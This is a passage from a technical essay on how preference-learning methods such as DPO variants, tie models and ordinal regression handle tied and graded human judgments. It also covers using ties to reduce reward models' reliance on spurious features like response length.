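| y wins | z wins | A cycle, so all three rewards are equal |

Only one of the four puts the responses in the right order. With many annotators, the flips would average out to the half-label result, but a typical dataset has only one label per pair.

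A tie model gives finite margins if we fix its tie parameter. With θ = 3, the Rao-Kupper fit puts neighbours 0.90 apart, correctly below the threshold of 1.10, and x 1.80 above z, correctly above it. Davidson's model with ν = 1 gives margins of 1.51 and 3.03, which are twice the half-label margins before rounding.

Three judgments are too few to also estimate the tie parameter. In the Rao-Kupper model, multiplying the threshold and all the margins by the same large number makes the three labels almost certain, so the best fit again has no finite values. Butler and Whelan note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that the extension with ties can have this problem, as the original model can. Developers should therefore estimate one threshold from many prompts or set it in advance.

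### When forcing a choice helps

The theorem of Liu and colleagues depends on annotators choosing at random when forced to break a tie. In the hypothetical procedure, annotators first choose between A, B and a tie, and then have to name a winner for each tied pair. If they name one at random, the learned margin shrinks as described above.

Suppose annotators who are forced to choose instead follow their impression, however faint. In the Rao-Kupper model, that impression favours A with probability σ(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model, so forcing a choice causes no bias. At a margin of 1, A wins 48% of judgments outright, and another 42% would be ties if ties were allowed. If annotators settle these by coin flip, A gets half of them and 68% of all judgments. If they follow their faint impressions, A gets 62% of the ties and 73% of all judgments, which is the correct share for that margin.

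Peirce and Jastrow were right two times in three when they had no confidence in their answers, so attentive judges who are forced to choose probably do better than a coin flip. Annotators may do no better than chance if they fall back on a habit such as picking the response on the left, which has the same effect on the data as a coin flip when the form randomizes the order of the responses.

Forced labels cannot show whether annotators followed their impressions or flipped coins for ties. If A wins 68% of the time, that is consistent with a true margin of 0.77 if they followed their impressions, or with 1.00 (θ = 3) or 1.28 (θ = 5) if they flipped coins. Liu and colleagues propose correcting the bias during training by solving their formula for the true margin at every step and subtracting the difference. The developer has to supply θ, and the correction introduces bias if annotators were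 in fact following their impressions. With θ = 3, it would turn a true margin of 1 into 1.29.

The size of the correction matters in practice because learned margins are often small. Liu and colleagues cite ten reward models that another team trained on HH-RLHF, a forced-choice dataset from Anthropic. For 83.6% of the pairs, the average margin lay between −0.6 and 2.94. In one pair, a user wants help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The annotator had to choose one, although few people would have a firm preference. The average margin for this pair was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models.

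If annotators follow faint impressions instead of flipping a coin, the information in a forced choice rises from 0.141 to 0.250 when the responses are equally good, and from 0.139 to 0.197 at a margin of 1. A tie option still provides more under the Rao-Kupper model, 0.281 and 0.273 respectively, because it records whether an impression was strong or weak as well as its direction.

A form can collect both ties and leans by offering a tie option and then asking anyone who picks it which way they lean. If the leans follow annotators' impressions, the information rises to 0.313 for equally good responses and 0.290 at a margin of 1. The maximum in this model is one-third, which would require annotators to report the exact strength of each impression. If the leans turn out to be random, the developer can ignore them and still use the ties, which a forced choice would have hidden.

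## Training on ties and graded labels: methods and results

For a decisive judgment, training minimizes the loss −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the recorded outcome. The same loss works for ties if the model also assigns them a probability, as the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models do.

### What a tie does to the margin

Chen and colleagues built two versions of DPO this way, called DPO-RK and DPO-D. Both keep DPO's margin d and change only the formula that turns it into the probability of each outcome:

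| Method | Loss if A wins | Loss for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(d) | None |
| DPO-RK | −log σ(d − α) | −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(θ² − 1) |
| DPO-D | log(1 + e⁻ᵈ + 2νe^(−d/2)) | log(1 + e⁻ᵈ + 2νe^(−d/2)) + d/2 − log(2ν) |

The tie loss in DPO-RK has three terms because the Rao-Kupper probability of a tie is θ² − 1 times the product of the two win probabilities.

The slope of log P shows which way a label pushes the margin, and how hard. In DPO-RK, a win for A pushes with strength σ(α − d), and a tie with strength σ(α − d) − σ(α + d). In DPO-D, the push from a tie is always the push from a win minus one half. The table uses θ = 3 and ν = 1, and positive numbers mean that the label raises the margin:

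| Margin d | DPO, win | DPO-RK, win | DPO-RK, tie | DPO-D, win | DPO-D, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.85 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.08 | −0.42 |

A win for A raises the margin whatever its current value, while a tie moves it towards zero. If one annotator picks A, another records a tie for the same pair, and the developer discards the tie, training on the win pushes the margin up without limit. When both labels are kept, their effects cancel at a margin of 1.27 in DPO-RK and 2.20 in DPO-D.

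DPO normally starts from a copy of the reference model, so every margin d begins at zero. A tie has no effect until updates on other pairs move its margin, and even then it restrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. If training makes both responses ten times less likely, d and the tie loss stay the same.

### Translation and summarization

To test these losses on translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a language model, BLOOMZ-mt-7b, and scored each translation with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares it with a reference. For each sentence, the highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the training pairs were ties. The source sentences were Chinese in one experiment and French in another.

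Chen and colleagues used TL;DR, a summarization dataset in which every pair has a labelled winner. To find ties, they first trained a DPO model on all the data and used that model's margins. For each prompt, they relabelled the pair with the smallest margin as tied, which produced about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and had another model compare its summaries with ones written by people.

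A policy can often score higher simply by moving further from the reference model. Chen and colleagues therefore trained each method at several values of β and compared performance at the same KL divergence. They found:

- Ordinary DPO did worse at nearly every KL divergence when the training data included the tied pairs, each with its slightly higher-scoring response as the winner. It also stayed closer to the reference model.
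- DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same pairs with the ties marked as ties, matched the best performance of DPO on clear pairs alone and reached it at a smaller KL divergence.

Ties kept the policy close to the reference model in every case. The formula for the best policy explains why. If people are equally likely to prefer either of two responses, the policy should keep the odds between the two responses the same as in the reference model. Each tied pair adds this constraint.

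Chen and colleagues' DPO-D results are also results for half labels, although the experiments were not designed to test them. They set ν to 1 in Davidson's model, which makes the DPO-D loss, apart from a constant, twice that of ordinary DPO with half the β and half labels for ties. The halved β does not matter here because they varied β anyway. DPO-D and DPO-RK performed about equally well, so these experiments give no reason to prefer a threshold model to splitting ties. Ordinary DPO did worse because it was trained with a winner named for every tied pair.

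### Telling ties from wins

A trained policy can also classify new pairs. Chen and colleagues computed the margin for each pair in a held-out translation set, half of it clear pairs and half tied pairs, and chose the likeliest outcome under the tie model. With θ at 3, the Rao-Kupper rule calls a pair tied when the margin is within 0.85 of zero. At β = 0.1, the accuracies were:

| Training | Overall | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
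|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

DPO trained on clear pairs did only modestly better than calling every pair a tie, which would score 50%. Modelling ties made DPO much better at recognizing ties but somewhat worse on clear pairs. All three methods did worse at higher β. At β = 1, DPO-RK scored 58.5% and DPO trained on clear pairs scored 50.1%.

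Some of the 13-point gap comes from the cutoff rather than the training. Davidson's rule uses a wider band, 1.39 on either side of zero, which raises the clear-pairs model's score from 60.1% to 65.3% without changing any margins. DPO-D scored 73.8% under the same rule, which leaves a gap of 8.5 points. The test pairs also came from the same BLEURT procedure as the training pairs, so a high score shows that the policy has learned which translations BLEURT scores as close.

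### Ties between correct answers

The published version of the study (NeurIPS 2025) adds experiments with two other kinds of tie, and Chen and colleagues report improvements over DPO in both. One experiment uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scores 70.9% before preference training. Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem and, if all eight were correct, marked a random pair as tied. They credit their methods' better accuracy to "higher preservation of correctness".

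Ties between correct solutions are like the draws on easy prompts that Tang and colleagues found on Arena. When pairs are labelled by correctness, DPO learns nothing from a problem whose answers are all correct, because no answer wins. Labelling two correct solutions as a tie keeps the problem in the training data and discourages the policy from favouring one over the other. This may be why the model kept more of its correct answers, although the tie loss alone would not stop both solutions from becoming less likely.

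In the other experiment, on translation from Chinese, a pair counted as tied when automatic metrics ranked its two translations differently. DPO-RK and DPO-D beat DPO on all the metrics in the test when each method used its best β. Ties defined this way resemble disagreement among annotators more than indifference, since each metric may score one translation well above the other. Pulling the margin to zero is still a reasonable compromise if the developer trusts the metrics equally.

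*TODO* also changes DPO to accept ties, using its own extension of Bradley-Terry, the Tie-rank Oriented Bradley-Terry model.

### When language models label the ties

Liu and colleagues, whose theorem gives the bias from forced choices, ran some of the earliest experiments in 2024. They first applied their bias correction to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's forced-choice dataset. For Pythia-160M, a very small model, the share of test pairs that it ranked correctly depended on the assumed θ:

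| θ | 1 (ordinary DPO) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.3% | 55.8% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

Liu and colleagues then trained the larger Pythia-2.8B with θ = 5 and compared its responses with those from ordinary DPO. Excluding ties, which both judges could declare, the corrected version won 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama3-70b and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2-72b. If many comparisons were ties, the practical advantage was smaller than these percentages suggest.

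In another experiment, they used the same two language models to label whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled 847 as equally good and Qwen 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2.2%. These figures are hard to reconcile with θ = 5, under which even responses with a margin of 3 would tie 19% of the time. The language models may have labeled far fewer pairs as ties than people would. Or the correction may have helped for a reason unrelated to ties, since it changes the size of every update.

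With so few ties, training on the full dataset would have shown little effect. Liu and colleagues therefore made smaller datasets with different shares of ties and compared ordinary DPO with a Rao-Kupper version, which they call TDPO. They used two language models, Llama and Qwen, one to label the ties and the other to judge the results. TDPO's win rate rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when the data contained only ties. With Llama's labels and Qwen as the judge, TDPO was ahead whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. It did slightly worse with the roles reversed, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Qwen labelling too many pairs as ties.

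They conclude that training on ties improves the reward, but the result for ties alone has a simpler explanation. If TDPO starts from the reference model, all its margins are zero and training on ties doesn't move them, so the model should barely change. Ordinary DPO learns from the winners that annotators had to name for the same pairs, so the comparison is then between a nearly unchanged model and one trained on close to arbitrary choices. This is good evidence that forced labels on tied pairs do damage, which agrees with the translation results, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything from the ties.

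Liu and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of human-labelled ties. They tested the tie model on simulated data with a known reward, and it recovered the margins more accurately than Bradley-Terry. The average improvement was only 0.02 to 0.04, even though the simulation followed the Rao-Kupper model exactly.

### From one threshold to several

Many forms ask how much better the winner is, and a tie is then the middle of a longer scale. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on such labels with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. On a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, six cutpoints divide the line of possible margins into seven intervals, one per label. If a label's interval runs from a to b, its probability is

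σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)

This is the extension of the Rao-Kupper model that Agresti described, with a neural network computing the rewards. Training fits the cutpoints and the network together.

The push on the margin d from a label covering margins from a to b is σ(a − d) + σ(b − d) − 1, which is zero when d is halfway between a and b. Each label except the two at the ends therefore pulls the margin towards the middle of its interval, just as a tie pulls it towards zero. For example, if "slightly better" covers margins from 0.5 to 1.5 and the current margin is 3, that label pulls the margin down with a strength of 0.74, because a response so far ahead should have received a stronger label.

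Developers have more often adapted the Bradley-Terry loss by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues compare their method with three such adaptations. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a larger margin for stronger labels. The developers of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from NVIDIA, multiplied the loss by a larger weight instead. Other developers assigned each label a probability that the winner is really better. The table shows what each method does with a pair labelled "slightly better":

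| Method | Loss for "slightly better" | Margin where the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | −log σ(d − 1) | None |
| Scaled loss | −log σ(d), with double or triple weight for stronger labels | None |
| Soft label | −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d) | 1.10 |
| Ordinal regression | −log [σ(1.5 − d) − σ(0.5 − d)] | 1.00 |

With fixed margins and scaled losses, a "slightly better" label raises the reward gap between two responses less strongly, but never lowers it. The same is true of DPO-RK when it is trained on wins alone, since it then becomes DPO with a fixed margin of α. Soft labels set a target gap beyond which training no longer raises it, but the developer has to choose that target, whereas ordinal regression learns it from the data.

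Learning the cutpoints can fail in the same way as learning a Rao-Kupper threshold from too few labels. If every training pair falls in the correct interval, no finite values give the best fit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing the squares of the cutpoints.

They trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose graded labels come from people. They then measured how often each reward model put the better response first on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

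| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal, symmetric cutpoints | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordinal, separate cutpoints on each side | 75.1% | 60.1% |

The symmetric version is best on average, by one or two points, and beats all three hand-made methods in seven of the twelve individual comparisons. Without symmetry, ordinal regression has no advantage over them. Symmetry is a sensible assumption if the order of the responses on the screen has no effect. It also halves the number of cutpoints to learn, so the gain may come as much from the simpler model as from learning the cutpoints.

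On RewardBench, one of Afsharrad and colleagues' models made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They emphasize a larger difference in the size of the errors. When their model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for Bradley-Terry. The number of errors is the more trustworthy comparison, because reward scales are arbitrary and the penalty on cutpoints may keep their model's rewards small. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry rewards by ten would reduce that model's average error to 0.38 without correcting any rankings.

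Training an ordinary reward model and fitting the cutpoints afterwards would take less compute. Afsharrad and colleagues tried this on the hand-made methods, and the best resulting model predicted the exact label for 16.1% of 448 test pairs, compared with 29.7% when they trained rewards and cutpoints together. Guessing evenly among the seven labels would give about 14%, and two of the three models with added cutpoints did worse than that. The cutpoints were probably fitted badly, since always predicting the most common label should have done at least as well as guessing. The result is still in the same direction as that of the translation experiment, where a policy trained only on clear pairs recognized few ties.

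In another test, they moved labels by one level, an error as large as mistaking a tie for a slight preference. Even when they altered every label, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They attribute this to the cutpoints absorbing the shift. The result also limits the benchmark's use for studying ties, since its scores hardly depend on where the boundary between a tie and a slight preference lies.

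### Treating a label as a share of the population

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, avoid cutpoints by turning each label into a number between 0 and 1. A win for A is 1, a tie is 0.5 and a win for B is 0. On a five-point scale, "slightly better" could be 0.75. If Z is the number for a pair, the loss is

−Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d)

This is the familiar half label for ties and a soft label for the other grades. They add a condition for the numbers to be correct: for any pair, the average of Z over annotators must equal the share of the population that prefers A. They compare this with Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average of 787 guesses was within a pound of the actual weight.

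To make the condition more plausible, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. A tie would then mean an even split, so an annotator with a firm preference could still record one. Such labels are useful for estimating a population average, but they don't show whether people are divided or indifferent.

An annotator with a threshold violates the condition. Suppose 80% of people would choose A if they had to follow their impressions. The table compares a forced choice, the three-level labels that Liu, Pan and colleagues simulate, and a Rao-Kupper annotator with θ = 3:

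| Labels | A wins | Tie | B wins | Average Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Simulated, three levels | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Rao-Kupper annotator | 57% | 35% | 8% | 0.75 |

The Rao-Kupper average is too close to one half, which is the same bias that splitting ties produces. The simulated labels meet the condition exactly, but they have an unrealistic advantage because they can take only the two label values nearest to the true share, here 0.5 and 1. A simulated annotator with a tie option therefore never picks the less popular response.

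Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that, if the condition holds, finer labels give the same average loss as binary ones, so the choice of scale would not matter with unlimited data. With limited data, finer labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise, for the same reason that labeling a tie as one half adds less randomness than labeling it by coin flip.

Their experiments used labels that they sampled from the predictions of a large reward model with 27 billion parameters. They trained two much smaller models on about 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, averaging five runs:

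| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option accounts for most of the improvement, and two more grades add less than a point. The benefit would probably be smaller with real annotators, because they sometimes pick the less popular response even when they could record a tie. On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the tie option improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

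In a separate experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, loss | Gemma, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

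The last two columns give the loss against the large model's exact probabilities. A model that gives every response the same reward has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Both models reach this loss when they train only on ties, so again they learn nothing from ties alone about which response is better.

Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that including a certain share of ties in the training data helps. The gains in accuracy are small and irregular, and on RewardBench they are mostly no larger than the variation between runs. The effect on the loss is far clearer. When trained without ties, Gemma correctly ranked 94% of test pairs from the same source as its training data, but its loss was about nine times that of a model that scores both responses equally, because its margins were far too large. Replacing a quarter of the decisive pairs with ties removed most of the excess loss.

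The experiment also doesn't show whether ties improve the ranking itself. With 75% ties, only 8,192 decisive pairs remained, and accuracy held up well. The ties may have made up for the missing decisive pairs, or 8,192 may have been enough. Training on the 8,192 decisive pairs alone would distinguish these explanations, but the experiment doesn't include that condition.

Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the Rao-Kupper model needlessly complicated for reward learning. They argue that a reward model has to capture what people prefer but need not predict how often they tie, and that a five-point scale would require three parameters that are hard to tune together. Afsharrad and colleagues have since addressed the tuning problem by learning the cutpoints during training. The ordinal-feedback method also requires choosing label values. The paper suggests 0.25 and 0.75 for slight preferences but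 uses 0.2 and 0.8 in its experiments. The argument that a reward model need not predict tie rates holds up better, since half labels did as well as the threshold model in translation and summarization, and retuning β can correct much of their bias. However, half labels remain a poor choice when tie rates differ greatly between prompts.

### Why ties from people could behave differently

None of these experiments tests a tie option that human annotators used. Chen and colleagues built ties from automatic scores, a model's margins or correct answers, while the two groups led by researchers named Liu relied on language models and a reward model. Afsharrad and colleagues used human labels from HelpSteer3, but its form had no middle option.

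Ties constructed from metric scores make a loss that pulls margins to zero look better than it would on ties labeled by people. Two translations with nearly identical scores have a margin near zero by that metric, so pulling it to zero does little harm. Ties labeled by people can have a large margin, for example when both responses fail or the annotator was careless.

The choice of tie model could matter much more when ties are careless. At a margin of 5, a tie in DPO-RK lowers the margin about 49 times as strongly as a win raises it, so one careless tie cancels about 49 correct judgments. In DPO-D, it cancels about 6 at the same margin and about 21 at a margin of 7.5. The second figure is a fairer comparison because Davidson margins are larger. A developer could limit this effect by giving careless ties a small fixed probability at every margin, as perception researchers do with lapses.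 The ties that Chen and colleagues built included no careless labels, so they could not reveal this difference between the models.

Liu and colleagues blame the scarcity and cost of suitable data, but Arena already has many ties from people. Researchers could train three versions of the same model, one on Arena's decisive votes alone, one with the ties added as half labels, and one with them added as Rao-Kupper ties, keeping "both are bad" votes separate throughout. People would judge the resulting policies at equal KL divergence. To test whether the reasons behind a tie matter, researchers could repeat the training with an equal number of ties built from close automatic scores.

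## Ties as evidence of what should not matter

Suppose an annotator reads two explanations of a tax rule, one 300 words longer than the other, and judges them equally good. If the annotator is right, the extra words added nothing, and a reward model should not give credit for them. The same reasoning applies to flattery or bullet points. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, base a method called tie training on this reasoning. A developer finds pairs of equally good responses that differ in such features, picks a winner in each pair at random, and adds the pairs to the ordinary training data.

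### Why decisive pairs leave weight on length

Moya and colleagues divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which only correlate with quality in the training data. They assume that annotators ignore the spurious features and that the reward is a weighted sum of all the features. With one feature of each kind, say quality and length, the reward margin between the winner and the loser is

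d = aq + bs

Here q is how much better the winner is than the loser, and s is how much longer. Training has to find the weights a and b, and b should be zero.

To solve for the weights, they assume that margins are small, so that σ(d) is close to 1/2 + d/4. A decisive label pushes b with strength (1 − σ(d))s, and training settles where the average push is zero. The same reasoning for a gives a second equation:

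- mean(q²) × a + mean(qs) × b = 2 × mean(q)
- mean(qs) × a + mean(s²) × b = 2 × mean(s)

DPO leads to the same margins in this approximation, whatever the value of β.

Suppose one response in each pair is better by either 1 or 3 units of quality, equally often, and annotators pick it 60% of the time in both cases. The better response is 100 words longer than the other in 80% of pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest, but the annotators pay no attention to length. If we measure s in hundreds of words, the solution is a = 0.144 and b = 0.067, so 100 extra words add almost half as much reward as a unit of quality. A response would therefore outscore another that is one unit better if it were 300 words longer.

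Length gets this weight because it improves the fit. Annotators are equally reliable on small and large quality gaps, so the ideal margin is the same for both, but quality alone would make the margin three times as large for large gaps. The better response is usually longer at both gap sizes, so putting some weight on length makes the two margins more equal. More pairs give more precise estimates of the averages in the equations, but b still converges to 0.067.

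Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this. The weight on a spurious feature is "generically" nonzero if winners differ from losers in that feature on average, or if the feature correlates with quality. They split the error after deployment into a part that shrinks with more data and a part, caused by changes in the correlations, that more data from the same source cannot reduce.

"Generically" allows for cases in which the two effects cancel exactly. These include the standard case, in which annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with a margin proportional to the quality gap and the equations give b = 0, though Moya and colleagues treat exact cancellation as a rare coincidence. The theorem therefore describes annotators who depart from that model, as those in the example do. Real annotators probably do too, since they have thresholds and lapses. Stopping training early can also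 leave weight on length, because the first training step raises b whenever winners are longer on average.

### What ties add to the loss

Now add a tie between two equally good responses of different lengths, and enter it once with each response as the winner. The average loss for the two labels is approximately

log 2 + d²/8

Since q is zero, d equals bs, so the loss rises with the square of b and does not depend on a. This is what Moya and colleagues mean by saying that ties add curvature only in spurious directions. Random labels have the same effect on average.

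If the longer response's reward is higher by 1, a label in its favour raises this margin with a strength of 0.27, while a label against it lowers the margin with a strength of 0.73. The two labels are equally common, so on average the margin falls until it reaches zero.

Decisive pairs are still necessary, because ties provide no evidence that quality deserves a positive weight. Let p be the share of decisive pairs in the data, and let v be the average squared length gap in the ties divided by that in the decisive pairs. The new weight on length, as a fraction of the old one, is at most

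p / (p + (1 − p)v)

With 75% decisive pairs and a ratio v of 5, the bound is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375. In the example, b falls from 0.067 to 0.020, which is 30% of its former size and within the bound. The weight on quality rises slightly, from 0.144 to 0.155, because less of its effect is now attributed to length. It would be 0.160 if length were left out of the reward altogether. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the weights on causal features also ended up much closer to the values they would have had without any spurious features.

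With many spurious features, the bound assumes that the ties vary equally in all of them. If they don't, one weight can rise while the others fall. For example, if longer responses also tend to have more bullet points and the ties differ only in length, some of the weight can move from length to bullet points. This is why Moya and colleagues' more general theorem includes a stability condition. It also gives developers a reason to collect ties that differ in many ways at once.

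### Tests with reversed correlations

Moya and colleagues first tested the formula on linear models, and the measured reductions matched it. But the simulated annotator in this test gave some weight to the spurious features, so part of what tie training removed was the annotator's own preferences.

They then tested a small neural network on simulated pairs. Each item had a hidden quality score, some features that reflected it and others that merely correlated with it, and a fixed random network scrambled them together. After training on decisive pairs alone, the network picked the better item about 25% of the time when the correlations were reversed, much worse than guessing. Increasing the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000 did not fix this. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, though the benefit appeared only with larger training sets.

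The last experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, which had to choose the better of two hotels for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the correct answer. Other details, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training. Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 5,000 decisive pairs, either alone or with enough near-ties added to make up 30% of the data. In "high-contrast" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best possible spurious details and the other had the worst. In "low-contrast" ties, these details followed quality as usual. Both kinds of tie had random labels.

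| Training data | Same correlations | No correlations | Reversed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Adding high-contrast ties to the training data raised accuracy under reversed correlations by more than 22 points without lowering accuracy on ordinary test pairs. The models trained with ties had more training data, which could account for some of the improvement over decisive pairs alone but cannot explain the ten-point gap between the two kinds of tie. In separate runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under reversed correlations from 64.1% to about 75.5%.

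The model in the last row does better with reversed correlations than with none, probably because reversed details differ little between two hotels of similar quality, so a small leftover weight on them rarely changes the answer. Random details can differ a lot between such hotels, so the same weight can change the answer when the choice is close.

These are favourable conditions for tie training. Moya and colleagues decided which details were spurious, so they knew exactly which hotels were nearly equal, though a real traveller might well prefer a newer building. No people labelled any pairs, and the language model only chose between options, so the experiment doesn't show whether tie training makes a model write less padded or less flattering responses. The theory covers only linear rewards with small margins. The other experiments suggest the effect extends further, but Moya and colleagues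 say testing on natural preference data remains an important next step.

### Finding ties that differ

Developers who let annotators record ties could use the ones they now discard. They could also create ties by editing responses. If they know which feature is a problem, they can change it directly, for example by padding a response without adding content. If they only have suspicions, they can rewrite responses to vary length, style and formatting, and ask annotators to check that the quality is the same.

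Moya and colleagues also suggest making ties from responses to other prompts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies a version of this to reward models by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. Neither answer addresses the question, so bullet points should not help either of them. This is easy to do on a large scale, but a reward model could learn to ignore bullet points in irrelevant answers and still reward them in relevant ones.

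*RRM* (2024) earlier used added data to stop reward models from rewarding features unrelated to the prompt. Moya and colleagues describe *RRM*'s labels for neutral pairs as soft, whereas tie training uses ordinary winner and loser labels and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

### Why ties hurt performance in translation

Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made their translations and summaries worse. But in each tied pair of translations, they labelled the one with the slightly higher BLEURT score as the winner, and Moya and colleagues warn that labelling ties in a single direction introduces bias.

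Chen and colleagues' Davidson version of DPO comes much closer to tie training, and it did not lose performance. As they set it up, it amounts to giving each tie a label of one half, or equivalently, entering every tie once in each direction and every decisive pair twice.

The margins on held-out translations show the difference between the two kinds of label. These are the results at β = 0.1:

| Training | Average margin, clear pairs | Standard deviation of margins, tied pairs | Ratio |
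|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| DPO, with a winner named for each tie | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DPO-D, ties marked as ties | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO-RK, ties marked as ties | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

DPO trained only on clear pairs gave one of two nearly equal translations a very large margin over the other. Adding tied pairs with one translation labeled the winner reduced these margins, but it reduced the margins on clear pairs even more. Only labeling these pairs as ties reduced their margins relative to those on clear pairs, which is what we want if the differences between tied translations should not matter.

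The two studies also measured different outcomes. Chen and colleagues tested translation of the same general kind as in the training data and scored it with BLEURT, the metric that had produced the labels. Moya and colleagues' theory predicts no benefit there, since relying on a spurious feature does no harm until its correlation with quality changes. If BLEURT gives higher scores for some irrelevant feature, a model that stops relying on that feature may even score lower.

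However, ordinary DPO barely raised its margins on the tied pairs during training, which suggests that the labelled winners followed little pattern the model could learn. The labels may have done harm more as noise than as a consistent bias. Random labels add the same kind of noise if each tie appears only once, so it is probably safer to enter each tie twice, with each response winning once. Retraining ordinary DPO on the same pairs with original, random and two-way labels would show how much the choice of labels matters.

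### When a tie hides a difference

Tie training treats tied responses as equally good, but under a semiorder a tie shows only that their scores differ by no more than the discrimination threshold. Moya and colleagues argue that near-ties are enough if the hidden differences in quality are small compared with the differences in spurious features. Because near-tied responses still differ slightly in quality, the loss also penalizes the weight on quality and reduces it a little. In their simulation, the average squared difference was 0.1 for each causal feature and 5 for each spurious one, and the method worked almost as predicted.

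However, that simulation drew the two kinds of difference independently, and the hotel experiment assigned the high-contrast details at random. Neither tests what happens if the longer of two tied responses tends to be slightly better or worse.

This could easily happen. Suppose annotators are biased towards length, contrary to the theory's assumption, and 100 extra words make up for a loss of 0.2 units of quality. They will tend to record a tie when the longer response is slightly worse, because its length hides the defect. The opposite is also possible. Longer responses are often better in general, so the longer of two tied responses may have a small advantage that annotators do not notice. The table adds such ties to the earlier example, again as a quarter of the data and with v equal to 5:

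| Ties added | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Value of 100 words, in units of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.144 | 0.067 | 0.47 |
| Equally good responses | 0.155 | 0.020 | 0.13 |
| Longer one worse by 0.2 per 100 words | 0.151 | 0.041 | 0.27 |
| Longer one better by 0.2 per 100 words | 0.158 | −0.001 | −0.01 |

In the third row, ties still help, but as their share grows, the value of 100 words approaches 0.2, the annotators' own rate of exchange, rather than zero. Training on ties can remove a preference for length that the model picked up from correlations, but not one that determines which pairs annotators call ties. In the last row, the value approaches −0.2 as the share of ties grows, so the model learns to penalize length.

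Comparing two tied responses with a third can reveal small differences between them, as the earlier semiorder examples showed, but only differences in the quality that annotators perceive. If all the annotators overrate length, the third comparison will not expose that bias, though more careful judges might. A developer could have experts check a sample of ties and count how often the longer response is actually worse. Training on ties from careful judges can then reduce the reward model's weight on features that impress hurried judges, but it will not remove any bias that the careful judges share.

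### Why not train on slight preferences?

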